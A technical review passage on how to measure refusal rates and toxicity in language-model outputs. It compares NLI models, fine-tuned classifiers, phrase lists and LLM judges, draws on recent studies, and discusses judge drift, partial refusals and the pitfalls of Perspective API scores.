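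BTZSC is a limited guide to judging responses. It covers only English and doesn't include refusal detection. Its texts are mostly reviews, news, social media posts and comments. The texts closest to chatbot output are machine-written news summaries labelled for factual accuracy, on which no model scored above 0.58. Models also had to pick one label per text, whereas a refusal judge usually applies a threshold to a single label. The LLMs had at most 12 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the much larger models that many researchers now use as judges. Some models may also have seen the public datasets during training. The ranking is a good reason to try a reranker or a newer NLI model, but it doesn't show that either will recognise refusals.

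### How much a few hundred labels help

In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared zero-shot models with fine-tuned ones using 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims, including one that a single couple owns almost all the water in California. Human annotators had labelled each comment as believing the claim, correcting it, or neither, with equal numbers of each. All the zero-shot models chose among the same three general labels, such as "spreads misinformation".

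| Model | Macro F1 | F1 for belief | Seconds per comment | API cost per 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bart-large-mnli | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.05 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.20 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 8.96 | $3.11 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 11.82 | $0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 10.48 | $1.32 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.004 | none |
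| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.007 | none |

The times for the Claude and Gemini models include network delays, and their costs cover two sets of labels and some repeated calls. The local models have no API cost but need a computer to run on, and the fine-tuned ones need labelled data.

Lee and colleagues call *bart-large-mnli* the strongest practical zero-shot baseline because it is fast, cheap to run and, in their view, treats the three classes fairly evenly. Its accuracy of about 0.33 is a poor reason to use it, since random guessing among three equally common classes would score about the same. Its F1 for corrections was only 0.17.

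However, the test was unnecessarily hard for the zero-shot models. Their input contained the comment but not the claim it was about, while the fine-tuned models could learn about each claim from 240 labelled comments. The template for *bart-large-mnli* also produced ungrammatical hypotheses such as "This text is about spreads misinformation".

More specific labels helped in some cases. With labels such as "outrage" and "endorse", *bart-large-mnli*'s score rose from 0.31 to 0.54 on the water claim but hardly improved on the other two claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65, 0.52 and 0.54 on the three claims, still below RoBERTa's 0.69, 0.62 and 0.56. Lee and colleagues wrote these labels after reading the annotated comments, which probably inflates the results.

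Anyone who plans to check a judge against several hundred human labels could instead train a classifier on some of those labels. All responses to the same prompt must then go in the same set, either training or test. If one model's refusal of a prompt is in the training set and another model's refusal of the same prompt is in the test set, the classifier can label the second refusal correctly by recognising the topic.

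Other comparisons also favour fine-tuned encoders, within limits. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, found that they matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews, news and encyclopedia topics, for between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost. But each encoder had at least 25,000 training examples, and stronger LLMs have since appeared. In *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned encoders do best when a label depends on patterns in the text, while LLMs lead when it depends on deeper meaning or world knowledge. Recognising a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" depends on patterns, but noticing that a helpful-sounding answer leaves out the one step the user needed depends on meaning.

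### The case for a fixed classifier

A small classifier is cheap and fast to run. At the speeds Lee and colleagues measured, a fine-tuned RoBERTa would label 29,000 short texts in under four minutes, and *bart-large-mnli* would take about 24 minutes. Responses are often longer than Reddit comments, so real runs would be slower, but a researcher could still rescore everything after each change to the study. The responses also stay on the researcher's own computer, which matters if they contain private conversations.

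Repeatability may be more important for research. Valdes Gonzalez points out that anyone can store and rerun a fine-tuned encoder's files, including the weights, tokenizer and settings. If someone disputes a refusal rate years later, they can score the same responses with the same model. The classifier also outputs logits, so a researcher can use labelled data to choose a threshold. Many LLM services return only a label, or a probability that can't be compared between versions.

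These advantages depend on having the weights. A classifier that runs only on a company's servers can change or disappear. Jigsaw, for example, is shutting down Perspective API. A researcher who downloads an open-weight LLM also gets a fixed judge, but it needs more powerful hardware than a classifier does.

The main weakness of fixed classifiers is that they cannot follow detailed instructions, and most score the response without the prompt. Their scores are repeatable but not necessarily accurate, since a fixed classifier makes the same mistake every time. It may also become less accurate as newer models phrase their refusals differently.

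### The case for an LLM judge

An LLM judge can take the user's prompt as input, so it can distinguish a "No." that answers a question from one that refuses a request. It can also apply a definition that takes a paragraph to explain. For example, the instructions could define a referral to a doctor as a refusal only if the response also withholds the information the user asked for.

The price is often manageable for a single study. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that judging 7,000 responses with GPT-5 costs about $15. At that rate, judging 29,000 would cost roughly $62. The cost matters more when a team tests every new version of a model or when a judge scores millions of responses during training.

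Written criteria do not ensure that LLM judges agree. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, ran seven judges on about 563,000 responses to identify the harmful ones. Five were prompted LLMs and two were LLMs fine-tuned for safety classification. Their agreement was low, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.23. One pair had a kappa of just 0.03, even though both judges used Claude Haiku 4.5. Their instructions differed, so much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of harm.

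Instructions that mean the same thing can produce different labels. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 LLM judges 880 items, each with two versions of the instructions. One version was "Is this statement factually correct?" and another was "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each version unchanged, because a judge can label the same item differently by chance.

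On these yes-or-no questions about facts, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points more than repetition did. When the task was to rate a summary's coherence from one to five, the extra drop was 18.1 points. Labeling refusals is more like the yes-or-no task, but the extra drop on that task ranged from about 1 to 14 points depending on the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured stability separately from accuracy, so a judge they found consistent can still be consistently wrong.

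Two smaller experiments differ on how much a prompt's wording affects a judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two equivalent prompts changed which answer a judge usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), one judge kept 92% of its verdicts on 299 conversations when the prompt changed. It agreed with other judge models on only 77% to 90%, so the choice of model mattered more than the wording there.

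NLI models are also sensitive to wording, as Goldzycher and Schneider's results with different hypotheses showed. Only a trained classifier avoids this problem, since there is no wording to choose. With either of the others, it is worth scoring a sample with a second wording and reporting how much the rate changes.

### When the judge changes during a study

An LLM judge that runs on a company's servers can change even when the researcher changes nothing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model behind a name. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), researchers ran the same prediction task on GPT models for 18 months and saw the error change sharply within a day of one undocumented update.

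Announced upgrades can also shift a judge's scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. In every pair, the newer model was harsher or more lenient than the older one, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Averaging several calls to the same judge made its scores steadier but did not correct this bias. One model also became unavailable partway through the study.

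If a judge becomes stricter between two rounds of testing, a model may appear to refuse more often even though its responses have not changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the model. The researcher keeps a fixed set of human-labelled responses, called anchors, and has the judge rescore them at intervals. Because the anchors stay the same, any shift in their scores beyond ordinary noise must come from the judge.

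Sunkavalli found that 20 anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest change needed about 100. A yes-or-no refusal label carries less information than an essay grade, so a refusal study may need more anchors. The researcher should also record the exact model name and the date of every run, and rescore the old responses before comparing rates from different versions.

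### Combining judges

A cascade runs a cheap judge on every response and sends only the uncertain cases to an expensive one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this with classifiers that read written criteria. The cascades saved money but were at most 2.7 points better than the best single judge, even with the most favourable thresholds. The classifiers and LLMs tended to make the same mistakes, and on tasks with graded labels they agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right.

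Another option is to have an LLM label a large sample and then train a smaller model on those labels. *How2Everything* used 73,000 GPT-5 judgements to train an 8-billion-parameter judge. It agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of a human-labelled test set, but with the majority of human annotators on 80.5%. The smaller model is cheaper and its weights are fixed, but it can learn GPT-5's mistakes.

The test labels must also describe the responses rather than the prompts. Jeon and colleagues trained encoders on the majority vote of their seven judges, but the labels in their final test came from the prompts. Such a test would count a refusal of a harmful request as harmful, so a high score would not show that a judge can recognise a harmful response.

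## Scoring refusals

A refusal rate depends on which responses the researcher counts as refusals. Suppose a user names two companies and asks a chatbot which one's shares to buy. Here are six possible responses:

| Response | Does it decline or disclaim? | Does it choose a company? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't look up current share prices." | Yes | No |
| "I don't give personal investment advice." | Yes | No |
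| "When will you need the money back?" | No | No |
| "Index funds spread your risk across hundreds of companies." | No | No |
| "I'm not a financial adviser, but I'd buy the first." | Yes | Yes |
| "I can't choose for you, but the first has much less debt." | Yes | Partly |

Four responses decline or disclaim, and four give the user no help with the choice, but only the first two do both. Two studies that define refusal by these different criteria could report the same refusal rate for a model while counting different responses.

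### Inability, clarifying questions and deflection

The first response in the table claims an inability, while the second states a policy. Von Recum and colleagues distinguish these as "cannot" and "should not" refusals. How much the distinction matters depends on the prompts. Of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected with their harmful prompts, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and only 1% claimed a lack of capability. Prompts asking text-only models to transcribe recordings would produce far more "cannot" responses. Counting these as safety refusals would make a model look more cautious than it is.

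Safety refusals and refusals of requests beyond a model's capabilities can also change independently. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) removed a pattern in several models' internal activity that is associated with safety refusals. Afterwards, Gemma 2 refused none of the requests for hate speech or help with crimes that it had refused before, but it still refused 45% of the requests that were beyond its capabilities. A single refusal rate would have averaged the complete drop in safety refusals with the partial drop in the other kind.

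Clarifying questions are harder to classify. In a test with one prompt and one response, a question such as "When will you need the money back?" leaves the user without an answer, although in real use it might lead to one. A separate label works best for these responses, particularly if the prompts are vague or incomplete.

Deflection means offering something other than what the user asked for, as in the response about index funds. It is common in refusals of harmful requests. Of the responses that Li and colleagues labelled as non-compliant, 39% gave the user substantial alternative information or help. Their LLM judge agreed with human labels less on whether a response did this (kappa 0.61) than on whether the model had complied (kappa 0.86).

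The choice of rule can greatly change the refusal rate. In the same study, 77% of responses delivered none of the requested output, 4% delivered part of it, and in another 2% of cases the provider's safety filter blocked the request before any response came back. The refusal rate is 83% if all three count as refusals, but about 47% if only responses that delivered nothing and offered no substantial alternative count.

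Blocked requests need a separate rule because there is no text for a judge to score. Scores can also be missing because an LLM judge refuses to label a response. This happened with 0.5% of responses in the study by Li and colleagues, which used GPT-5.5 to label material about crimes and abuse.

### Partial refusals

Li and colleagues count a response as full compliance if the model announces a refusal but then writes the requested essay in full, because they judge only what the model delivers. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) would count the same response as a partial refusal, because its definition covers any response that does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer, an ethical caution or some other element of refusal.

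One study tested whether models refuse to write harmful text about some demographic groups more often than others. The researchers first collected each model's most common refusals, checked them by hand and searched the responses for them, which settled about 72% of cases. They then gave each model some examples and had it label its own remaining responses as refusal, partial refusal or compliance.

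Two graduate students labelled a sample of 500 responses. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Label | Judge | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 433 | 421 | 427 |
| Partial refusal | 48 | 25 | 27 |
| Compliance | 19 | 54 | 46 |

If only full refusals count, the judge's refusal rate is 87%, close to the annotators' 84% and 85%. Counting partial refusals as well makes the judge less accurate, with a rate of 96% compared with the annotators' 89% and 91%.

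The judge's main mistake was to label compliant responses as partial refusals. It did this with 27 of the 54 responses that Annotator 1 considered compliant. Khorramrouz and Levy found that the models labeled some passages as elements of refusal when the annotators did not. The paper reports 80% precision and 42% recall for the judge on partial refusals, but the counts imply the reverse. The judge found 20 of the 25 partial refusals that Annotator 1 identified, and Annotator 1 disagreed with 28 of the judge's 48 partial refusal labels.

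People also found partial refusals difficult to label. At least one annotator used the label for 35 responses, but both used it for only 17 (48.57%), compared with 97.21% for full refusals. The F1 score of one annotator against the other is 65% for partial refusals, so the judge's 53% to 55% is not far below what a second person would achieve. The gap is much larger for compliance, where the F1 score is 88% between the annotators and 52% to 58% for the judge.

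The paper's headline figure, a weighted F1 of over 92%, doesn't reflect any of this because most of the sample consists of easy refusals. Separate scores for each label are more useful for assessing performance on partial refusals.

Researchers can avoid committing to one definition of refusal by recording whether each response declines or disclaims, and whether it supplies all, some or none of what the user asked for. They can then calculate the refusal rate under any of the rules above without scoring the responses again.

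### A zero-shot judge beside a phrase list

The study by Leidinger and Rogers is the clearest example of an NLI model used to judge refusals. They tested whether chat models reproduce stereotypes, with a method borrowed from research on search engines, which have a history of offensive autocomplete suggestions. They gave each model the beginning of a question, such as "Why are older women", and recorded what it wrote next.

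The researchers combined 12 question openings with 171 social groups in eight categories, including age, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received every prompt twice, once alone and once with a system prompt telling it to be respectful and avoid prejudiced content. They took one response each time, limited to 20 tokens, or about 15 words.

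Two judges then labelled the responses. The first, string matching, counted a response as a refusal if it began with any phrase on a list. The second was the NLI checkpoint *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli*. The paper's description of the method doesn't specify the hypothesis, the threshold or whether the premise included the prompt, so the NLI refusal rates can't be reproduced from it.

These are the refusal rates from the two judges, in percent:

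| Model | Phrase list, no system prompt | NLI, no system prompt | Phrase list, system prompt | NLI, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 71.60 | 71.89 | 98.71 | 51.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.02 | 36.73 | 45.16 | 23.90 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 40.37 | 32.28 | 26.58 | 19.20 |
| Zephyr-7B | 18.34 | 21.46 | 15.57 | 21.12 |
| Sailor-7B | 8.38 | 20.31 | 9.48 | 30.89 |
| Starling-7B | 7.04 | 15.52 | 24.28 | 14.46 |
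| Falcon-7B | 0.00 | 29.36 | 0.00 | 6.99 |

The phrase list and the NLI model gave the same label to 76.93% of responses, with a kappa of 0.44. Their average refusal rates across all 14 runs are almost the same, at 30.5% and 28.2% respectively, because their disagreements largely cancel out. Similar overall rates are therefore not evidence that two judges are classifying the same responses as refusals.

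The gap matters most for Llama-2, where the two judges give opposite results on whether the system prompt made the model more cautious. With the prompt, its refusal rate rose from 72% to 99% when scored by the phrase list but fell from 72% to 51% when scored by the NLI model.

For Falcon, the phrase list found no refusals, while the NLI model found them in 29% of responses without the system prompt. Falcon's developers had not trained it with a chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message ends, so Leidinger and Rogers gave it the bare text. Falcon often finished the question first. For example, it completed "Why are Asian mothers" with "strict?" and then added that the topic was controversial. A judge that checks only the start of a response will miss any refusal or disclaimer that comes later.

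Searching the whole response for the same phrases would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag a story in which a character says "I'm sorry". If Falcon has already supplied the stereotype, it is also debatable whether the response should count as a refusal. Some of the disagreement between the two judges may therefore come from different definitions of refusal rather than errors.

### Why neither judge can serve as the truth

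Leidinger and Rogers built their list of about 200 phrases by extending a shorter one from other researchers. Many of the phrases are typical of refusals, such as "I cannot" and "I'm not comfortable". Others, including "Good question", "Hello!", "I believe", "I'd be happy to" and "The reason", would usually introduce an answer to an ordinary question.

The listed phrases make more sense as responses to unfinished questions. If the prompt is "Why are older women", a response that begins "I'd be happy to" probably goes on to ask for the rest of the question. "It seems your question" and "I assume you", also on the list, suggest the same thing. Other entries, such as "There are many misconceptions", introduce an objection to the stereotype. The list therefore seems to measure whether a model did anything other than complete the sentence. That is reasonable to study in autocompletion, but it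 groups refusals with clarifying questions and corrections.

It may also explain some of the gap for Llama-2. The list includes "As a caring", "As a respectful" and "As a responsible", and the system prompt includes the phrase "care, respect, and truth". If Llama-2 repeated those words at the start of its responses, the phrase list would count them as refusals whatever came next. The NLI model would count them only if the rest of the text entailed its hypothesis. With a limit of 20 tokens, the response might stop before Llama-2 had declined anything.

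The NLI figures are no safer to rely on. Leidinger and Rogers compared the judges with each other but reported no human refusal labels, so we can't tell which was more accurate. The NLI model may also have been less accurate on fragments that end mid-sentence, since its training pairs were mostly complete sentences.

They did argue that the two judges ranked the models almost identically, even though the rates differed. Spearman's rank correlation can test this. It is 1 if two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, the formula is:

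ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The paper doesn't report this correlation, so the results here are calculated from its published rates. Without the system prompt, the squared differences add up to 12 and the correlation is 0.79. With the system prompt, they add up to 26 and the correlation is 0.54.

The claim of nearly identical rankings is fair for the runs without the system prompt, where all the models except Falcon are in the same order. It does not hold for the runs with the system prompt, where Sailor is sixth by the phrase list but second by the NLI model. With only seven models, one or two changes of this size have a large effect on the correlation, so neither correlation figure is precise.

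Comparisons between social groups are even less reliable. Leidinger and Rogers used the phrase list for these and found the most refusals for prompts about peoples and ethnicities and the fewest for religion, with consistent refusals for prompts containing the word "gay". But each model answered only 12 prompts about each group in each condition. One wrong label changes a group's refusal rate for that model by about 8 percentage points, and the two judges gave different labels to nearly one response in four. Averages over categories or several models are more reliable than the rate for one group and one model.

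### How other judges compare with human labels

Two papers from 2026 checked their refusal judges against human labels. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues asked 32 models to design toxic proteins. Two annotators labelled 200 of the responses and settled disagreements by discussion. Joad and colleagues used responses to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. Three of the researchers labelled these responses separately.

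Both papers tested string matching and a language model trained to recognise refusals. The SORRY-Bench judge is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on human refusal labels. WildGuard is an open safety classifier that also detects refusals. Quan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with no examples in the prompt.

| Study | Judge | Agreement with human label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | String matching | 77.5% | 0.54 |
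| Quan and colleagues | SORRY-Bench judge | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Quan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 0.88 |
| Quan and colleagues | One annotator against the other | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| Joad and colleagues | String matching | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Joad and colleagues | WildGuard | 96.3% | 0.93 |
| Joad and colleagues | One annotator against another | 89.7–95.3% | 0.79–0.91 |

GPT-4o and WildGuard agreed with the human labels about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, or slightly better. This doesn't mean they are better than people, because the final label in each study is a consensus, which removes some individual mistakes, while agreement between two annotators reflects the mistakes of both.

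Neither paper tested a zero-shot NLI model. Since Leidinger and Rogers didn't report human labels, none of these studies shows how accurately an entailment judge detects refusals. A researcher who wants to use one has to measure its accuracy on their own responses.

The types of error matter as much as the totals. These counts follow from the precision and recall that Quan and colleagues report for their 200 responses, of which 94 were refusals:

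| Judge | Refusals found | Refusals missed | False alarms | Refusal rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 53 | 41 | 4 | 28.5% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 87 | 7 | 13 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 10 | 2 | 43.0% |
| Human consensus | 94 | – | – | 47.0% |

String matching had a precision of 93.0% but a recall of only 56.4%, so it would have given a refusal rate of 28.5% when the true rate was 47%. The SORRY-Bench judge made more mistakes than GPT-4o but came slightly closer to the true rate, because its missed refusals and false alarms partly cancelled out. This cancellation was partly luck, and in a sample with fewer refusals the false alarms would outnumber the missed refusals.

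The SORRY-Bench judge's error rates also seem to vary between models. It wrongly flagged 13 of the 106 compliant responses in the sample (12%) as refusals. Yet Quan and colleagues report refusal rates of 0.0% for ten models, each with 631 responses. At a 12% error rate, the judge would have flagged dozens of responses from each model. The errors must come mainly from certain models or certain kinds of response, so the average error rate is a poor guide to any one model's.

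### Why string matching did well once and badly once

String matching had a kappa of 0.80 in one study and 0.54 in the other. Some of this difference comes from which responses the researchers counted. Joad and colleagues calculated their main figures from the 401 responses on which the annotators agreed, leaving out 49 ambiguous ones. Quan and colleagues kept the disputed responses in their sample, which made the test harder.

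When Joad and colleagues put back the responses that annotators had disagreed on and used the majority label, WildGuard's agreement fell from 96.3% to 89.5%. That implies it matched the majority on only about 17 of the 49. The disputed responses that WildGuard classified as refusals included requests for clarification and responses that mentioned a limitation before offering some help.

Joad and colleagues regard these as ambiguous cases, not systematic errors. But even when annotators are uncertain, a judge that consistently gives such cases the same label can bias the estimated refusal rate. If WildGuard labeled all 49 responses as refusals and the majority disagreed on 32, these responses alone would make its refusal rate about 7 percentage points too high.

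The studies also used different phrases and models. Quan and colleagues searched for 31 phrases from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". The refusals this search missed mostly used indirect language. Their 32 models came from many developers and included releases from 2026, whereas the main experiments by Joad and colleagues used three older models. If the XSTest responses also came from older models, they probably contained more stock phrases.

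Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released in early 2026 did so in between 0% and 4%. A list of refusal phrases built around "I'm sorry" would therefore have found most refusals from the earlier models but would miss many from the later ones. Using it to compare old and new models could show a fall in refusals that never happened.

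Newer refusals are usually still clear. In the same study, 90% of refusals explicitly rejected the requested action. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, began one with "I'm not going to help with this." A person would immediately recognise this as a refusal, but it contains no apology, no "I cannot" and no mention of being an AI.

A phrase list can still be a useful first step. Khorramrouz and Levy drew theirs from the most frequent responses of the models they were testing, so it matched those models' wording. Their two-step judge had an F1 of 98.4% on full refusals. Anyone using this approach should rebuild the list for each new model and read a sample of the responses it flags. The second step should then judge every response the list doesn't match, because the absence of a listed phrase is weak evidence of compliance.

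It is also better if a model doesn't judge its own responses. In the study by Khorramrouz and Levy, each model judged its own responses in the second step, so differences between models could partly be differences between judges. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares four models on bias, toxicity and truthfulness and uses one of them, Claude Haiku, as the judge. Every model then has the same judge, but Claude Haiku might give higher scores to responses in its own style. Using a judge from outside the comparison avoids both problems.

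If a study needs only a yes or no, a trained refusal judge such as WildGuard is a better starting point than string matching or an untested NLI hypothesis. An LLM judge with written definitions is more suitable for separate labels such as clarification or partial refusal, although results from Khorramrouz and Levy suggest that these labels will be much less reliable. With either judge, the researcher has to check its labels on the new responses and correct the measured refusal rate for its errors.

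### Removing refusals before other scoring

Most studies that measure refusals also measure how toxic or positive the remaining responses are. Leidinger and Rogers removed every response that their phrase list flagged as a refusal before scoring toxicity, sentiment and regard. This was reasonable because hundreds of identical apologies would otherwise dominate the averages. But removing refusals also changes which responses each average covers, by a different amount for each model.

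Llama-2 is the extreme case. With the system prompt, the phrase list removed 98.71% of its responses, leaving about 27 out of nearly 2,100. Its regard score rose from 29.38 to 81.24, by far the highest in the study, but the second score is based on so few responses that it is weak evidence of any improvement in how the model describes social groups. Leidinger and Rogers left such scores out of their charts when the refusal rate was above 90%, although they included them in the table of results.

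A model's toxicity rate can depend heavily on whether refusals are included in the denominator. With the system prompt, the classifier flagged two Llama-2 responses as toxic, which is 0.1% of all its responses but about 7% of the 27 that remained after refusals were removed. Without the system prompt, Falcon had 162 toxic responses and no refusals according to the phrase list, so its rate is about 8% either way. Llama-2 is therefore far less toxic than Falcon if refusals are included, and about the same if they are not. Both calculations are correct, but the first includes the effect of refusing, while the second describes only what the model writes when it does not refuse. The second is also very uncertain because it is based on just two toxic responses.

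The choice of judge for removing refusals also affects the later scores. If the NLI model had removed them, about 1,000 of Llama-2's responses would have remained instead of 27, and the model's average regard could have been very different. For Falcon, the NLI model would have removed 29% of the responses. Some of those probably contained a stereotype followed by a disclaimer, so removing them could have hidden the content the study was meant to find. Only full refusals should therefore be removed. Partial refusals should stay in the set, because a toxicity score should cover anything the model wrote before or after it declined.

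Removing refusals before scoring can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose both models receive the same 1,000 prompts, 100 of them provocative. Model A answers all of them and produces 30 toxic responses, all to provocative prompts. Model B refuses the 100 provocative prompts, answers the other 900 and produces nine toxic responses. The toxicity rate among answers is 3% for Model A and 1% for Model B, so Model B appears safer. But on the 900 prompts that both models answer, Model A produces no toxic responses and Model B produces nine.

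Comparing models on the prompts that they all answered removes this distortion, but the shared set may be small and will exclude the most difficult prompts. Three figures are therefore worth reporting for each model: the refusal rate, toxic responses as a share of all prompts, and the toxicity rate on the shared prompts. Each average should appear with the number of responses it is based on.

Another shortcut is to keep refusals in the data but give them a fixed low toxicity score. Suppose a program assigned 0.05 to any response containing a word such as "harmful", on the assumption that it must be a refusal. A response that called immigrants "harmful parasites" would then also get 0.05. The rule would also lower the average for models that often discuss harm, whether or not they refuse. With a fixed score, the refusal judge's mistakes become part of the toxicity figure, where nobody can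 check them. It is safer to score every response with every classifier, save the results in separate columns, and decide afterwards which rows to include.

Separate columns are also useful because a response that isn't a refusal may still fail to provide what the user wanted. Quan and colleagues ran model-designed proteins through software that predicts whether a sequence is biologically plausible and toxic. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet the share of requests that led to a sequence passing every check was 24.1% for GPT-5.2 and 24.4% for DeepSeek-V3. Mistral-Small-24B also refused nothing, but only 1.6% of its responses passed. Across all 32 models, the refusal rate was almost uncorrelated with the share that passed (−0.05).

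## Scoring toxicity

Studies that record refusals usually also record a toxicity score, and for years the standard source of that score has been Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or examine it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussions and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 tested Perspective itself, usually as a baseline for other abuse detectors, and the remaining 18 were critiques. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) scored seven models with it as recently as January 2026. The service is due to close on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to recompute the many results that depend on it.

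### Four classifiers and their training data

Perspective API was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. That definition requires both conditions, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the people who labelled the training comments could label a comment toxic if it met only one. It is also unclear what leaving a discussion would mean when a chatbot is answering a single user. The service returns separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit language, but studies usually keep only the main toxicity score.

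Detoxify is a free package of classifiers that run on the researcher's own computer. Its Original version is a BERT model fine-tuned on a dataset of about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. Its Unbiased version is a RoBERTa model also trained on a dataset of about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform, with extra labels for mentions of identity groups. Jigsaw published both datasets for public competitions. Detoxify's scores therefore reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and agreement between Detoxify and Jigsaw's Perspective is weak evidence that either is right. According to its documentation, Detoxify treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intention.

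Some studies use a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset of GPT-3-generated statements about minority groups. Most of the hateful statements contain no slurs or swearing, so the classifier has to learn to recognize implicit hate, such as a polite claim that some group is less intelligent. It is a sensible choice for responses about social groups, but a low score is weak evidence that a response doesn't insult the user, because the training data contains no such insults.

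An NLI model can also score toxicity, with a hypothesis such as "This text is rude, disrespectful or abusive". *bart-large-mnli* made mistakes on hate speech and Wikipedia comments, so using such a judge without testing it first is risky.

### What a score of 0.7 means

*aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for language models, takes a Perspective score of 0.7 to mean that seven out of ten human moderators would call the text toxic. Gehman and colleagues also treated the score as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Calibration adjusts a classifier's scores so that, for example, 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are toxic.

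Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic. The 70% would then hold only for a similar mixture. If toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set, the probability for another mixture follows from the odds:

odds that the text is toxic = score / (1 − score) × share toxic / share not toxic

For a score of 0.7, the first fraction is 2.33. If one response in 100 is toxic, the second fraction is 1/99, which gives odds of 0.024, or a probability of about 2%. If one in ten is toxic, the probability is about 21%. A model's average score is therefore a poor estimate of the share of its responses that are toxic, and it is usually far too high when toxicity is rare.

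The score reflects how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A text that scores 0.9 may be no more offensive than one that scores 0.6. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, rejects Perspective for this reason, notes that Detoxify has the same limitation, and uses LLM judges instead.

Long responses are also a problem because Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, or about 80 English words. Hartmann and colleagues note that the published documentation omits this limit. A response that turns abusive after two polite paragraphs could therefore get a low score. The continuations in RealToxicityPrompts were far too short for this to matter, but chat models' answers often run to several hundred words. Splitting these answers into passages solves the problem but carries the same risk of extra false alarms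 as it does for refusals.

### From scores to a result for a model

Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and scored each continuation without the prompt. They summarised the scores in two ways. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones. Its toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 88%. The benchmark *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) reports both measures but gives most weight to toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that the classifier labels toxic.

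The measures can disagree about which model is worse. In this invented example, two models continue two prompts three times each:

| | Scores for prompt 1 | Scores for prompt 2 | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Toxic fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.55 | 100% | 33% |

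Model A's highest scores on the two prompts are 0.95 and 0.45, which average 0.70, and Model B's are both 0.55. Model A is worse by expected maximum toxicity, but Model B is worse by toxicity probability because both of its prompts led to a score above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would cut Model B's toxicity probability from 100% to zero and leave Model A's at 50%.

The score measures certainty, so the highest-scoring continuation may not be the most offensive one, although expected maximum toxicity is often described as a worst case. The maximum is also sensitive to false positives, because one harmless sentence with a score of 0.9 sets the result for its prompt, even if the other 24 continuations all score 0.05.

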